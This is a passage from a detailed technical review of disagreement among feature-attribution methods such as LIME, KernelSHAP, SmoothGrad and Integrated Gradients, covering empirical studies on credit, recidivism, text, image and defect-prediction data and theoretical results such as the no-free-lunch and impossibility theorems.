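| AG News (sentences) | Words, about 44 per sentence | LSTM | 7,600 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 (photographs) | Pixels or regions | ResNet-18 | 1,449 |

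The German Credit models sort applicants into high and low credit risk. The LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, sorts news sentences into four topics. ResNet-18 is an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Krishna and colleagues explained its predictions for photographs from PASCAL VOC because that dataset includes maps that divide each picture into regions.

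The models varied in accuracy. The LSTM predicted the right topic for 90.7 per cent of test sentences, and the four COMPAS models were right 82 to 84 per cent of the time. On German Credit, the neural network was right for 70 per cent of test applicants and the boosted trees for 69 per cent. Calling every applicant a good risk would do about as well, since 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks. An attribution can describe a poor model accurately, but the disagreement measured on these two models is weak evidence about models that a bank would use.

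All six methods work on the logistic regression and the neural networks, which gives 15 pairs for each model. Random forests and boosted trees have no useful gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP work on them, which gives one pair.

Four of the methods approximate their result by sampling or by taking small steps, and too few samples would add noise. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples or steps until the attributions stopped changing much. On the tabular data, they used 3,000 altered copies for LIME, 1,500 samples for SmoothGrad and 1,500 steps for Integrated Gradients. They computed KernelSHAP exactly on COMPAS and with 3,000 samples on German Credit. On text, they used 500 samples or steps for all four methods.

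### Defendants and loan applicants

On COMPAS, Vanilla Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. This held on every measure, at every value of k, and for both the logistic regression and the neural network. The four pairings of a method from one pair with a method from the other disagreed just as consistently. The pattern was broadly the same on German Credit.

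The linear credit-score example produced the same two groups, but for logistic regression much of this result follows from algebra. The model's gradient is its coefficients multiplied by one positive number, so Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad rank the features identically for every defendant. If the baseline is zero, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients must also produce the same ranking as each other. The neural network is therefore the more informative case. It produced the same two groups, so knowing that two methods both use gradients is not enough to predict whether they will agree.

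For the neural network on COMPAS with k = 5, scores were slightly higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other four measures. Random rankings would produce a similar difference, because their expected scores are 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.50 on pairwise rank agreement, but 0.14 on rank agreement.

As k increased, rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell. Random rankings have the same expected score on these measures at every k, so chance does not explain the fall. It means that the methods matched more often in the first few positions than further down, so someone who reads only the top two or three features will see somewhat less disagreement.

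The standard errors on COMPAS were at most 0.009, so explaining more defendants would hardly have changed the averages. But these errors reflect only the choice of defendants, not how much the scores would change after retraining the same network from a different random start.

Disagreement was stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were lower for both the logistic regression and the neural network, whether the comparison used the top quarter, half, three quarters or all of the features. Krishna and colleagues suggested that matches are less likely with more features because there are more possible orders and signs. Even for random rankings, expected rank agreement falls from 0.14 with COMPAS's 7 features to 0.05 with German Credit's 20, so some of the drop would occur even if the methods were equally closely related on both datasets.

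Krishna and colleagues also found that disagreement on the neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement on the logistic regressions. They suggested that more complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods make different errors. The evidence for this is weak, because only two models per dataset allow a comparison of all 15 pairs of methods, and on one of them some pairs must agree for algebraic reasons. The direction does match a 2021 result from Neely and colleagues, who found lower agreement on DistilBERT than on the simpler BiLSTM.

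### News sentences

On AG News, with k = 11, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues interpreted this as disagreement on more than 90 per cent of the top features. That is too strong, because many of the mismatches may be words that both methods rank in their top 11, but in slightly different positions. Random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02, so a score just under 0.1 is several times chance.

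Disagreement looks smaller when measured by feature agreement. Gradient times Input and Vanilla Gradient scored 0.61, so they shared six or seven of their top 11 words on average. Random rankings would share about three in a sentence of average length.

Rank correlation over all the words was also well above zero: between 0.4 and 0.6 when LIME was compared with other methods, and between 0.2 and 0.4 when KernelSHAP was. The four gradient-based methods correlated well with one another. Integrated Gradients was the least similar to the rest, but it still correlated better with them than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

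The two groups of methods that Krishna and colleagues found in tabular data are less distinct on text. Vanilla Gradient and Gradient times Input disagreed strongly on COMPAS but shared most of their top words on news sentences. A practitioner who learned from tabular data which methods agree could not safely assume that the same methods agree on text.

KernelSHAP's low correlations may be partly noise. For an average sentence, it has to estimate 44 attributions from 500 altered copies, whereas on COMPAS it evaluated every possible combination of features. Krishna and colleagues found no significant change in the attributions beyond 500 copies, but they measured change by the distance between attribution values, which the largest values dominate. Dozens of unimportant words could still change rank from one run to the next, and every word affects a rank correlation over the whole sentence.

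### Photographs

LIME and KernelSHAP explained each photograph by scoring the regions in its map. They agreed closely on all six measures:

| Measure | LIME with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.95 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.93 |
| Sign agreement | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation | 0.90 |
| Rank agreement | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.82 |

The result was almost the opposite for the gradient-based methods, which scored individual pixels. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues described disagreement between the other gradient-based methods as similarly high, and made no exception for the two pairs that had agreed on tabular data.

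They concluded that disagreement may depend on how finely the features divide an image. This is plausible, but the experiment changed both the features and the methods. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods that both switch the same regions on and off and fit a linear model to the results. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had already disagreed on COMPAS, which contains tabular data rather than images. To isolate the effect of the features, a researcher could sum each gradient-based method's pixel scores within each region and compare the same two methods again.

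The two comparisons also differ greatly in the number of features. PASCAL's maps outline whole objects, so a picture usually has only a few regions, while ResNet-18 normally receives about 50,000 pixels. Two methods score 1 if they rank those few regions in the same order. With pixels, two heatmaps can both concentrate on a dog and still have a correlation near zero if the ranking uses signed values and the positive and negative pixels alternate differently within the dog.

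Two related methods can share a fault, so the 0.90 does not show that explanations of images are reliable. Users could still draw the same conclusions from the two heatmaps that scored 0.001, since nobody reads a heatmap one pixel at a time.

### Changes between the 2022 and 2024 versions

In the preprint, Krishna and colleagues report that 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some of the defendants in COMPAS. In the 2024 journal version, the number is 14 of 15. A pair is counted even if its correlation is negative for only a few of the 1,482 defendants, so the higher number does not mean that almost all the methods contradict each other.

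The count of 14 is a poor measure of typical agreement. It leaves out only one pair, so it must include at least one of the two pairs that agree strongly on average (Vanilla Gradient with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input with Integrated Gradients). With seven features, two random orders have a negative correlation nearly half the time, so even methods that agree much more than random orders do will sometimes have a negative correlation. The count still matters to the users concerned, because an applicant or defendant receives one explanation, not an average.

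In 2022, Krishna and colleagues noticed that disagreement was higher on German Credit than on COMPAS, and higher still on text, and they suggested that it may worsen as the number of features increases. For the 2024 journal version, they tested this with 7 to 128 features and found no drastic change in disagreement, which weakens the suggestion.

The new test is better evidence than the original comparison, which used COMPAS, German Credit and AG News. Those datasets differ in their models, amount of training data and kind of input, as well as their number of features. The choice of measure also matters, because the rank agreement expected by chance falls from 0.14 with 7 features to less than 0.01 with 128. If rank agreement stayed level over that range, the methods would be agreeing more relative to chance.

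Markus and colleagues used a similar idea in *Understanding the Size of the Feature Importance Disagreement Problem in Real-World Data* (2023), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They noted that little was known about the size of the problem in real-world data, and designed a way to measure how different elements of a dataset's complexity affect disagreement. They modified real data and compared disagreement before and after each change. Two of their four datasets came from IPCI, a database of Dutch general practitioners' records, and the other two were open-source.

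This design can separate influences that a comparison of COMPAS with German Credit cannot. Modified medical records are also more realistic than fully synthetic data, although each modification makes them somewhat less realistic.

The softer measures that Krishna and colleagues added in 2024 gave somewhat lower disagreement, which was inevitable for weighted rank agreement. Even so, they show that some mismatches under the strict measures were small shifts in position. Some disagreement remained under the softer measures, so small shifts do not explain all of it.

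### A median below 0.5

Krishna and colleagues report average scores for each pair of methods on each model, and show how the scores for some pairs are distributed. Neither version of their paper reports an overall median, but Sarpong and Commey credit them with finding a median Spearman coefficient of less than 0.5 for pairs of explanations across all six methods and four tasks. The confusion may have begun with the 2024 version of Krishna and colleagues' paper, which uses 0.50 as a threshold for describing disagreement.

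A median over all the experiments would not mean very much, because it would mostly describe one network, the LSTM that classifies news sentences from AG News. The design allows about 178,000 rank correlations across all models, predictions and pairs of methods. Roughly 114,000 of these, or 64 per cent, would come from that LSTM because AG News has the largest test set. German Credit would supply less than 4 per cent.

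It is unclear whether that median would be above or below 0.5. On AG News, KernelSHAP's correlations with other methods were below 0.5, LIME's were between 0.4 and 0.6, and those among the gradient-based methods were generally higher. The claim may be roughly true, but it is not a finding of Krishna and colleagues.

### Software defects

Shin and colleagues' 2021 study of defect prediction compared models rather than explanation methods. In *Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?* (2022), Roy, Laberge and colleagues measured disagreement between two methods, LIME and SHAP, also on defect prediction. They used the feature, rank and sign agreement measures from Krishna and colleagues' preprint.

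A later study by some of the same researchers added a third method. *XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and BreakDown on gradient-boosted models that predict which files in a program contain defects. The data came from open-source Java projects such as ActiveMQ, Camel and Lucene. SHAP and BreakDown agreed most. LIME agreed less with both, and slightly less with BreakDown than with SHAP.

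Roy and colleagues also asked whether the methods differ more often about the order of the top features or about their signs. They took the features that two explanations had in common in their top k, and counted how many of them had different ranks and how many had different signs. In the notation of the six measures, these counts are

$$k\,(\text{FeatureAgreement} - \text{RankAgreement}) \quad\text{and}\quad k\,(\text{FeatureAgreement} - \text{SignAgreement}).$$

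Features that appear in only one list do not affect either count. Differences in rank were far more common than differences in sign, and the number of sign differences was most often zero.

Methods can differ in rank much more easily than in sign. If one feature moves from fifth place to first, the four features it overtakes also change rank, even though their order relative to one another stays the same. Signs are usually positive or negative, so two random signs match half the time. Comparing rank disagreement with sign disagreement therefore exaggerates how much more the methods conflict about order than about direction.

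If the signs had been random, explanations with five shared features would have differed in sign on two or three of them on average. Most had no sign differences, which suggests that LIME, SHAP and BreakDown usually agree on whether a top feature makes a defect more or less likely. This may be more useful to a developer deciding what to fix than agreement on whether a feature ranks second or third.

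### News summaries

The studies above used models that choose a class or estimate a risk, but Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, measured disagreement on language models that write text. They used BART to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset, and PEGASUS to write longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. They explained summaries of 500 articles from each dataset with LIME, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP (which Neely and colleagues called Grad-SHAP) and the models' attention weights.

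A summary is a sequence of words, not a single number, so the attributions have to cover many outputs. Aswani and Shetty computed scores for the tokens in the article and combined them into one score per sentence, which made sentences the features to rank. This avoids some of the trouble with neighbouring words.

On XSum, attention and DeepLIFT were the most similar pair, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64 and a pairwise rank agreement of 0.75. LIME was the outlier. Its Spearman correlation was 0.10 with attention and 0.15 with Gradient SHAP. Its pairwise rank agreement with attention was 0.54, barely above the 0.50 expected from random rankings.

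On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, pairwise rank agreement ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, which is again not far above chance, though Aswani and Shetty described it as a general level of consistency. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.44, between attention and Gradient SHAP, then 0.38 between attention and DeepLIFT. On this dataset, attention and DeepLIFT had the highest agreement only by the top-k measures, although Aswani and Shetty concluded that this pair agreed most on both datasets.

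Aswani and Shetty attributed the lower agreement on CNN and Daily Mail to the length and complexity of the articles, which average about 760 words compared with 431 in XSum. For attention and DeepLIFT, feature agreement with k = 11 was 0.75 on XSum and 0.60 on CNN and Daily Mail. But shorter articles have fewer sentences, so the top 11 sentences chosen by two methods overlap more by chance. If a sentence averages 20 words, a typical XSum article has about 22 sentences and a typical CNN and Daily Mail article about 38, and random rankings would score about 0.5 and 0.3. Correcting for chance as Fleiss' kappa does lowers the two results to 0.50 and 0.44, a much smaller difference.

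The fall in Spearman's coefficient from 0.64 to 0.38 is harder to dismiss, since random rankings average 0 at any length. But the fall could be due to length, the style of summary, or the change of model from BART to PEGASUS, because the two datasets differ in all three.

BART and PEGASUS date from 2019 and 2020, and both are far smaller than current chatbots. Chatbots also write much longer answers, and an explanation could be about a single word of the answer or all of it. The scores for news summaries are therefore a poor guide to how much attribution methods would disagree about a chatbot's output.

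### Why there is no single figure

One file from Roy and colleagues' 2026 study is enough to produce very different figures. They list the five most important features of the file according to LIME and SHAP:

| Feature | Rank in LIME | Rank in SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines | 1 | 1 |
| Paths through the code, maximum | 2 | 3 |
| Paths through the code, mean | 3 | 4 |
| Lines added | 4 | 5 |
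| Lines deleted | 5 | 2 |

Only one feature has really moved. SHAP ranks the number of deleted lines second and LIME ranks it fifth, which shifts three other features by one place each. LIME gives added and deleted lines the same rounded weight, 0.06, so even their order in LIME is nearly arbitrary. By Roy and colleagues' count, two of the five features also differ in sign. The measures then give:

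| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement, top five | 1.00 |
| Pairwise rank agreement, these five | 0.70 |
| Sign agreement, top five | 0.60 |
| Feature agreement, top two | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation, these five | 0.40 |
| Rank agreement, top five | 0.20 |

Correct calculations could put the agreement between LIME and SHAP at either 1.00 or 0.20, so someone could report whichever figure supported the conclusion they wanted. A larger sample of files would make each average more precise, but it would not make the two averages converge.

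Whether agreement rises or falls with k can depend on the metric. In Aswani and Shetty's experiments, feature agreement rose as k increased, while rank agreement fell. For attention and DeepLIFT on XSum, feature agreement reached 0.75 at k = 11, whereas rank agreement was about 0.2 at k = 2 and lower at larger k.

Changing the set of features being ranked has a similarly large effect on measured agreement. Aswani and Shetty also divided each article into groups of sentences with related meanings and explained each group separately. On CNN and Daily Mail, feature agreement between attention and Gradient SHAP at k = 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.67. Two random top-four lists from a group of six sentences would already overlap by 0.67 on average, though Aswani and Shetty took this kind of rise as evidence that the division reduces disagreement. Measures that do not depend on k showed no such improvement,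 and on XSum the Spearman correlation between attention and DeepLIFT fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

Results for particular methods do not carry over reliably from one study to another either. Krishna and colleagues found that LIME agreed most with the other methods on tabular data and text, but in the summarisation study it agreed least. Both findings can be right, because the two studies used different models, different features and mostly different comparison methods. Average agreement across all pairs of methods is even less comparable between studies, because adding another method closely related to SHAP would raise the average without changing any explanation.

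The change in Neely and colleagues' LIME results showed that settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much LIME and KernelSHAP explanations vary when the model and input stay the same. He trained a random forest to predict from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then explained its predictions for 120 people several times with each method.

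Two runs of LIME on the same input, each using 5,000 altered copies of it, had a rank correlation of 0.944. This variation is instability within one method, not disagreement between methods. Noise this small could not explain correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 like those in the summarisation study, although LIME may be much noisier on long articles.

Patel also changed two software defaults that affect comparisons. By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four ranges and assigns a weight to the range the value falls in. With that option off, the weight is a slope, the rate at which the prediction changes as the feature increases. KernelSHAP's default settings can drop some features from the regression and give them exactly zero, which creates ties in the ranking. A researcher who kept both defaults could therefore get a different score for the same forest and the same 120 people.

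## Why methods differ on the same prediction

Sampling noise and software defaults cause some disagreement, but two methods can differ even when both results are exact. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat each method as a way of fitting a simple function to the model near the input. They attribute the differences to what each method counts as "near" and how it measures the fit. Han and Lakkaraju also co-wrote the paper by Krishna and colleagues.

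### Explanations as local fits

LIME openly fits a linear function to the model around one input, and Han and colleagues show that the other methods do something similar. Take the input $x$ and combine it with random noise $\xi$ to get an altered copy. The noise comes from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, which they call the neighbourhood. Then, from a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple functions, pick the one with the smallest average loss:

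$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi).$$

The loss $\ell$ grows as $g$ matches the model $f$ less closely on the altered copy, and its average can be zero only if $g$ matches $f$ on every copy. For all six methods, $\mathcal{G}$ contains the linear functions, and the weights of $g^*$ are the attribution.

| Method | Altered copies of the input | Loss |
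|---|---|---|
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the input | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with the Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Vanilla Gradient | Input plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
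| Gradient times Input | Whole input times a random number just below 1 | Gradient matching |

Squared error compares the outputs of $f$ and $g$, while gradient matching compares their gradients. A linear $g$ has the same gradient everywhere, so gradient matching approximates the varying gradient of $f$ with a single vector. The vector with the smallest average squared distance from that gradient is its mean. When Gaussian noise is added to the input, this mean is SmoothGrad, and as the noise shrinks, it approaches the gradient at $x$, which is Vanilla Gradient. When the noise multiplies the input instead, the chain rule adds a factor of $x_i$, and the result is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

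This explains why certain pairs of methods agreed on COMPAS. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad both add noise to the input, while Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients both rescale it. The explanation does not cover every method. DeepLIFT, for example, can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, so its attributions cannot come from fitting that function alone.

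Han and colleagues write that the methods differ only in neighbourhood and loss. Their losses also differ in what the linear function receives. In LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, it receives the noise itself (the on-off switches or the scaling factor), not the altered copy. For a linear model with coefficients $w_i$, these four methods therefore return $w_i x_i$, while Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad return $w_i$. The neighbourhood does not cause this difference, because a linear function fits a linear model perfectly in any neighbourhood. If the loss for Integrated Gradients used the altered copy on both sides, the method would return the average gradient along the line, without multiplying it by the input.

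The baseline in the table is also always zero, because features are removed only by multiplying them by zero. KernelSHAP normally replaces a removed feature with values from reference data instead, which is why it disagreed with Gradient times Input in the linear credit-score example.

### A feature that has reached its cap

The effect of the neighbourhood appears once the model is non-linear. Suppose a credit score counts income only up to a cap of 1 and adds 0.2 for each year in the job:

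$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.2\,x_2.$$

An applicant with an income of 2 and one year in the job, $x = (2, 1)$, scores 1.2. The baseline is zero for both features.

The income part is the function Sundararajan and colleagues used to illustrate Integrated Gradients, so the gradient again gives income 0 and Integrated Gradients gives it 1. The slope in years is 0.2 throughout, so the attributions are $(0, 0.2)$ for the gradient and $(1, 0.2)$ for Integrated Gradients, and only the second pair adds up to the whole score.

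SmoothGrad averages the slope over copies of the applicant with added Gaussian noise, here with a standard deviation of 1. The slope in income is 1 only for copies whose income falls below the cap, which requires noise below −1. This has probability 0.16, so the attribution is about $(0.16, 0.2)$.

| Method | Income | Years in job | What is true of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 0 | 0.2 | A slightly different income would not change this score, but a little more time in the job would raise it by 0.2 per year |
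| SmoothGrad, standard deviation 1 | 0.16 | 0.2 | Over random inputs around this applicant, the average slope is 0.16 in income and 0.2 in years |
| Gradient times Input | 0 | 0.2 | If the present slopes continued down to zero, losing all income would cost nothing and losing the year would cost 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.2 | Income supplies 1 of the 1.2 points that separate this applicant from one with zero income and zero years |

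Three of the methods rank years in the job first, while Integrated Gradients ranks income first. KernelSHAP with a zero baseline and LIME without its complexity penalty also give $(1, 0.2)$, because switching income off lowers the prediction by 1 point whether or not years are switched on.

These rankings depend on each method's settings as well as on the method. SmoothGrad's figure for income drops to 0.02 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and rises to 0.31 with a standard deviation of 2, which makes income the top feature. Integrated Gradients gives income 0 if its baseline is an applicant with an income of 1.5 and no years in the job, because both applicants' incomes are above the cap.

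### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues also prove that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another, unless the model is itself simple. For each function in the simple class $\mathcal{G}$, take its largest error in approximating the model $f$ over all inputs, and let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest of these errors. If an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ throughout its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

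In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the straight line from $x$ to the input where $g^*$ has its largest error. The largest loss on this line is therefore the worst error of $g^*$, which is at least as large as the worst error of the best function in $\mathcal{G}$.

For the capped credit score with incomes between 0 and 2 and absolute error as the loss, the best linear function is $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.2x_2$, which is wrong by 0.25 at incomes of 0, 1 and 2. Every linear explanation is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 for at least one income in this range. The gradient at the applicant gives $1 + 0.2x_2$, which is exact for every income above the cap but wrong by 1 at an income of zero.

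The theorem holds for any form of model and for both continuous and discrete inputs. But when $f$ is in $\mathcal{G}$, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem is trivial. It also allows very large neighbourhoods, since the line can run to the far side of the input space, and it concerns the largest loss there, not the average. Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood is futile. That follows for non-linear models. But the theorem does not compare two explanations, so it gives no estimate of how often or how strongly methods will disagree, and it cannot explain their disagreement on a linear model.

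### Testing the account

Han and colleagues tested the account on two datasets. One contained World Health Organization figures for predicting life expectancy (20 features), and the other contained applications for home-equity credit (24 features). For each dataset, they trained one linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, and explained predictions for 100 test cases.

They first compared the output of standard software for seven methods with that of their formula. On a network that predicts life expectancy, the software output for each method was closest to that method's own version of the formula. The methods also formed two clusters, with Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad in one and the remaining five in the other.

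Next they applied the methods to the linear regression, whose coefficients they knew. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad returned the coefficients, while the other methods returned the coefficients times the inputs. Han and colleagues hold that when a model is simple enough to be its own explanation, the method should return the model, so they prefer Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous data. For binary features, they recommend LIME and KernelSHAP.

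They also give an example of how switching continuous features on and off can miss an effect entirely. If a model contains $\sin(wx)$ and $wx$ equals $\pi$, the sine is zero whether the feature is on or off, although it rises and falls in between.

In the last experiment, they altered the features each method ranked as least important and recorded how much the prediction changed. A smaller change meant the method had identified unimportant features better. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Each group did best on the test that altered inputs in roughly the same way as its own methods, so the choice of test largely determines which methods do best.

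### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion from simulated data. They argue that disagreement comes mainly from how the methods measure effects, and not from some explanations being better than others. They sort the methods for neural networks into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What an attribution measures |
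|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad | How the output responds to a small change |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times Input, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | A contribution relative to a built-in reference, usually zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | A contribution relative to a baseline that the user chooses |
| Shapley-based | Deep-SHAP, Grad-SHAP | A contribution relative to the average over many reference inputs |

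LRP passes the output back through the network layer by layer according to fixed rules. Its basic form gives the same result as Gradient times Input on networks with ReLU activations.

Koenen and Wright generated outcomes from a sum of separate effects plus noise,

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 g(X_1) + \dots + \beta_p g(X_p) + \varepsilon,$$

with independent features. The function $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or had jumps, and other runs used categorical features. They trained a network on each simulated dataset and explained its predictions for 1,000 test cases, usually with 12 features and 200 repetitions. For each feature separately, they then calculated Pearson's correlation between its true effects in the 1,000 cases and its attributions.

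On data centred and rescaled in the usual way, most methods outside the prediction-sensitive group correlated well with the true effects. Without centring, methods with a zero baseline did worse, but using the feature averages as the baseline largely fixed this. Vanilla Gradient and SmoothGrad did badly throughout, with negative correlations on some categorical features. In another simulation with weak, medium and strong effects, the Shapley-based methods tended to do best on the weak and medium ones.

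The ranking of methods changed when Koenen and Wright tested whether the methods could identify which features matter at all. They simulated 20 features, only 10 of which affected the outcome, and checked whether those 10 got the largest attributions. Vanilla Gradient was nearly perfect for linear effects and categorical features, although it had failed the correlation test. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did noticeably worse than the Shapley-based methods, although the two groups had been almost indistinguishable before.

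Vanilla Gradient's low correlations are hard to interpret when a feature has a linear effect. The feature's true gradient is then the same for everyone, even though its contribution varies from person to person, so the correlation reflects only the network's small errors. Koenen and Wright hold that an ideal attribution for a linear model is proportional to the coefficient times the feature's value, whereas Han and colleagues want the coefficient alone. Vanilla Gradient meets only Han and colleagues' standard. No experiment can settle which standard is right, because they describe different properties of the model.

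### Why the simulated methods agreed

Koenen and Wright found that most methods gave proportional attributions, and they describe this as contradicting the disagreement problem. That conclusion is too strong, because their measure, Pearson's correlation, can be high even when methods differ in ways that users notice. Adding a constant to all of a feature's attributions does not change the correlation. In the linear credit-score example, Gradient times Input gives income $3x_1$ and KernelSHAP gives it $3(x_1 - 1)$, so the two correlate perfectly across applicants. Yet for the low-income applicant, the two methods have different top features and give income opposite signs.

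Koenen and Wright recognise this, and explain that the disagreement returns when the attributions are converted to rankings. On COMPAS, they also found that the methods ranked features differently for individual defendants, although the methods' attributions for each feature, except those from plain gradients, correlated strongly across defendants. The simulations therefore support their explanation of the disagreement, but do not show that there was none.

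The design also made agreement likely. When a model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree exactly if they share a baseline, because each feature's contribution is its own function's change from the baseline. When features interact, the two methods can differ, as they did on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Koenen and Wright say they left out interactions and correlated features, so their finding that baselines are the main cause of disagreement applies to settings without either.

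Correlated features introduce another choice, which Sarpong and Commey call the value function. When a feature is missing, a program can fill in values drawn at random from the data, or it can use conditional filling, which picks values that are likely given the remaining features. The two rules give the same Shapley values when features are independent, but otherwise they can differ. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ is always an exact copy of it. Both average 0 and equal 1 for this input. Random filling gives $(1, 0)$, which shows which feature the model uses. Conditional filling gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ because knowing $x_2$ is enough to know $x_1$, so this attribution shows which features carry the information.

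Some of the differences in the simulations arose because methods performed poorly, even by a standard that ignores the baseline, and not because they had different targets. Gradient times Input gave only moderate correlations for non-linear effects, which Koenen and Wright attribute to its reliance on a single slope. One version of LRP that weights positive and negative contributions unequally did little better than guessing in some settings.

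### What the impossibility theorems prove

Different targets are a problem because users don't know which one suits their purpose. One common purpose is to learn how the model's output changes when a feature moves a little from its present value, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods can be useless for this purpose.

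The theorems cover methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which for a baseline distribution $\mu$ means

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X).$$

The second property is linearity. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Vanilla Gradient is not complete, so the theorems do not apply to it.

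Bilodeau and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The feature can vary beyond the small range around its present value that the user asks about, and the baseline gives some probability to values outside that range. An all-zero baseline usually satisfies this.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in any way the user is considering inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

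Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any number $\phi$, there is a model that has that behaviour near the input and for which every complete and linear method gives the feature the attribution $\phi$. Three versions of the capped credit score illustrate this. In each, the score is $0.2x_2$ plus a function of income, and the applicant is still at $(2, 1)$ with a baseline of zero.

| Income's part of the score | Attribution to income | Effect of slightly more income |
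|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, 1)$ | 1 | None |
| $x_1 / 2$ | 1 | Score rises |
| $\min(x_1,\, 3 - x_1)$ | 1 | Score falls |

All three functions equal 0 at zero income and 1 at an income of 2. Under completeness and linearity, the attribution depends only on these two values, so an applicant who knows only the attribution cannot tell whether earning more would help.

The main theorem puts this as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the user accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that the user rejects the first. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

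$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so the attribution is no more informative than a coin toss. By contrast, for a small enough range, the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that respond to a feature from models that hardly do. That guarantee no longer holds when the user asks about larger changes.

These are worst cases, and real networks might not match them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed very simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baseline, any complete and linear attribution had the opposite sign to the slope for between 25 and 50 per cent of the models.

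They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and used the attributions for two tasks. The first was to work out whether increasing or decreasing a feature by up to 10 per cent of its range would raise the output more. The second was to detect features to which the output is sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to chance.

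Both tasks concern small changes, which suits the local methods. People also use SHAP to predict the effects of such changes, though a defender could reply that it was never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival in the analysis. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that users who know what they want to find out about a model should query it directly. In one example, with ten features and a limit on how steep the model can be, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90 per cent of the time, without ever wrongly identifying a model as sensitive.

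### Is disagreement unavoidable?

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one kind of conclusion does not follow from the results of methods that have two desirable properties. Their theorems do not compare the outputs of two methods, but some later descriptions turn them into a claim about disagreement. Sarpong and Commey, for example, write that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, "so disagreement among methods is mathematically unavoidable".

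For the models in the proof, all complete and linear methods agree on the feature's attribution, but that number is uninformative whichever method produced it. If two methods both ranked income first with an attribution of 1, their agreement would reassure the applicant, but neither would show whether earning more helps.

Complete and linear methods with the same baseline must agree on any model without interactions, so disagreement is not inevitable. The work on function approximation supports a weaker claim, that there is no reason to expect methods with different neighbourhoods, losses or baselines to agree on a complicated model.

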